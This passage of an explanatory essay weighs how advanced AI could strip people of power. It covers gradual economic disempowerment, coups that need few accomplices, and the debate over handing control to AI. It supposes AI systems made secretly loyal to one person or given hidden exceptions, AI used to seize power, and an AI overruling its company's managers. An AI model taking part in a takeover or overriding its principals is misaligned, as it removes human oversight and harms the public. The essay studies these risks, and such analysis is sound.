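| Revenue from AI companies | 100 | 2,850 |
| Total revenue | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share lost if a tenth of the people stop paying | 9% | 0.5% |
| Share lost if a company paying a fifth of the AI revenue leaves | 2% | 19% |

Before the change, a tax strike by a tenth of the people would cost the government more than four times as much as losing the company. Afterwards, losing the company would cost 38 times as much as the strike, so the government would have a strong reason to listen to the company. Schools and hospitals would now mostly be an expense, whereas the government used to recover part of their cost through the taxes of skilled and healthy workers.

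People would still elect representatives, but Ball warns that they can be on their way to disempowerment while they do. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they could still set goals but would be less and less able to achieve them. Every AI system in the example does what its owner wants, and every owner may be obeying the law.

### Why people might keep their influence

The government in the example also has three times as much money, so it could treat people better at little cost. Many pensioners do no paid work, but rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a lot from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before the new revenue arrives. Voting protects people only if officials and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that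 ignored the result, and AI could replace those officials and soldiers too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI companies need power grids, chip factories and investors. If millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting unrest could disrupt all of these. But an interruption would preserve people's influence only if they used the interruption to change the rules, and unrest can also bring an authoritarian government to power.

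Some evidence suggests that the process is slow. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture that Ball gave in October. He said that people who think AI will inevitably displace humans would have expected far more unemployment by now if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. This suggests that they expect displacement too soon, but a government could still come to depend less on its people once AI can do most jobs without help.

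The most serious objection is that people could ask aligned AI how to keep their influence, but even excellent advice wouldn't remove the incentives to replace people. Suppose each of 100 companies can gain $10 million by replacing its staff with AI, and each replacement does $20 million of damage, spread evenly over all 100. A company that replaces its staff bears only $0.2 million of the damage it causes, so an honest AI adviser would tell it that the replacement is profitable. If all 100 companies do it, each gains $10 million but suffers $20 million of damage.

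Everyone would be better off with a rule against gradual disempowerment, and AI could help people write one, but they would have to agree on it while they still had enough influence to pass it. This leaves people with a coordination problem even after developers have solved alignment. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people have lost, regulation to limit AI's influence, and international coordination.

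An AI aligned in the other sense, which pursues what is good for people rather than what its user intends, might refuse to make the replacement. That could prevent the damage, but the AI would be overruling the company's managers, which would give people a new reason to ask who was in control.

### Coups that need few accomplices

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to want it. A coup does, and obedient AI could make one much easier.

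People who seize power have always needed accomplices, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. If each accomplice had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a plot with 200 accomplices would have a 13% chance of staying intact, while one with five would have a 95% chance. Ball expects that states may soon be able to use force, at home and abroad, without the cooperation of soldiers or police.

Such a plot could take several forms. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. A developer could secretly train its models to be loyal to one person and then sell them to an army. A company could keep its best model to itself and use it to plan a takeover better than anyone else could.

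An AI that does what its user intends offers no protection against a coup by that user. Success at alignment could even make coups more attractive, because plotters with a perfectly obedient AI would not have to worry that it would keep the power it seized for them, when they had few people available to restrain it.

One answer is to make sure that several groups have powerful AI, so that none can dominate the rest. Ball favours this kind of balance but opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because any malicious individual could then easily harm millions of people. He also wants people to be able to trace high-stakes actions by AI systems to a responsible person or organisation. Traceability could deter a company from secretly selling disloyal weapons, but it would do little to deter a president who already controlled the courts.

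Developers could also train AI to refuse to take part in coups, as soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. This is promising because one model may do the work of many people, so one well-designed refusal could protect a whole institution. But a developer that can train the refusal can also train a hidden exception, so outsiders would have to inspect the model. They would also have to decide which orders the AI should refuse, which could be difficult in a constitutional crisis, when both sides may sincerely claim to be the lawful government.

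### The argument over handover

People could also choose to hand control to AI systems. In his October lecture, published the following month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball said that much of the AI industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. He called this a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He rejects both the outcome and the intuition. But he conceded that if AI companies without human managers began to outcompete the rest, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might not survive.

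The writer and scientist Ruxandra Teslo found a similar resignation in San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man building AI at a leading company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most. Teslo distinguishes people like him from the few who would accept human extinction if something better took humanity's place.

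Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with even more support inside AI companies. Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her acquaintances may not be typical. "Support" is also ambiguous, because the man she quoted preferred handover only if the alternative was extinction. Someone who would choose handover even if people could safely keep control holds a very different view.

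The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more positive case for handing over control. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for ..." This is the last of five arrangements he describes, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud, so someone could support handing over control without wanting AI to decide everything.

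Alexander's argument depends on the AI really being wiser and kinder than any government. If it is, people who overrule it will usually make things worse. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI has these qualities, and that she can't see what role the consent of most of humanity would play. A perfect test of the AI's character would answer the first objection but not the one about consent.

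In November, Sam Altman rejected a gradual handover as a "terrible idea", Castro reports. In OpenAI's proposals of 30 November, he and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which is one of their reasons for wanting to limit superintelligence. They also warned that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control. People could lose control even if the AI tried to obey them. If they can't understand what it is doing, they can't tell whether it has misjudged their wishes, and if they depend on it for every decision, they may be unable to change course. The risk is clearer still if "aligned" means that the AI does what is good for people, because such an AI might have a reason to disobey them.

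### Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

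He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of the second, though he thinks companies may have to slow down or stop where it threatens severe job losses or where AI develops its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

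Several writers doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points to an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely mainly objects that nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines, so Amodei can't pursue it and be truly democratic.

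The slide is weak evidence of what Amodei believes now. It dates from 2023, and *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Mowshowitz also finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Lovely's complaint is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. It also applies to Amodei's competitors, who are trying to build much the same thing.

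Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for a car but less clear for a tax office. If an AI prepares 1,000 decisions a day and an official has to approve each one, the official has about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The official would still be legally in charge, but the AI would be making nearly all the decisions. A government could hand over power this way, task by task, without anyone choosing to. An OpenAI employee known as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

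### Whether there is a better plan

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks the alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies have nothing better to offer than handover, which they know people deeply dislike, and that they speak vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out a solution.

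Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would also have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but objects that the plan relies on gradual improvements to today's methods. The plan also requires a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce.

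The claim that every other plan is worse or unstable is strong, because it would mean that no balance of power between people with superintelligent assistants could last. Countries have kept balances of power for long periods, but their leaders understood their own weapons and usually had time to wait for advice. If an AI could win a conflict in minutes, a leader who let it act without permission would have an advantage over one who didn't. In gradual disempowerment, companies have a similar reason to stop consulting people. Mowshowitz's view is therefore plausible if competition is fierce, but much less plausible if rivals can verify that everyone still requires human approval.

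The two choices Mowshowitz considers acceptable are difficult for different reasons. Refusing to build superintelligence requires lasting cooperation between rivals, while handing control to an AI requires one that deserves permanent trust.

### A route, an end state, or both

Handing control to AI is a route to a good outcome, rather than the end state, if people give AI authority for a limited purpose and can take it back. For example, an AI could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons until governments had built an institution to do so. If AI rules indefinitely, the handover is an end state. Chin and colleagues' first requirement separates the two cases, because people who can still change their goals and their ruler have kept control at the highest level.

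A calculation shows why people disagree about permanently handing control to AI even when they share the same forecasts. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Suppose also that a particular AI has a 90% chance of being as good as it seems, in which case it would produce a future worth 0.8, and that the future is otherwise worth 0. Handover is then worth 0.72. If people who keep control have a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then achieve a future worth 0.5, keeping control is worth 0.35. On these figures, handover would be better if the AI had at least a 44% chance of being good.

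But someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good life might value the same AI-run future at only 0.3. Handover is then worth 0.27, which is less than keeping control. The two people disagree only about how good the end state is, since they agree about every probability.

Some people object to more than the loss of self-government. Zhou (2026) wrote *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* partly because a friend had asked Anthropic's Claude to find a faster way through a video game that he had never tried to complete at speed. After giving it instructions for a couple of days, the friend had a world record. By Chin and colleagues' definition he was in control, since he set a goal and achieved it. If something was missing, it was his own part in the achievement, and people could lose that even if AI never governed anyone.

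Handing control to an aligned AI would relieve much of the transition problem, because a single trusted authority could set the pace and stop rivals from racing. It would also make specification much harder, because the AI's values would have to be good enough for every later decision, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and not just good enough for it to accept correction. People would have to be confident of those values before they gave up the power to change them. If people keep control, they can tolerate more mistakes in an AI's values, but they have to avoid losing that control through competition or ambition for as long as powerful AI exists.

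A handover meant to be temporary may become permanent, so it may not avoid this choice. Chin and colleagues warn that people can get worse at making decisions after relying on AI for a long time. If the chance that people could successfully take power back started at 100% and fell by 5% each year, it would be about 60% after ten years and 8% after fifty. A government that wanted to keep the handover temporary would therefore have to keep people practised at making important decisions, even though the AI would usually decide better.
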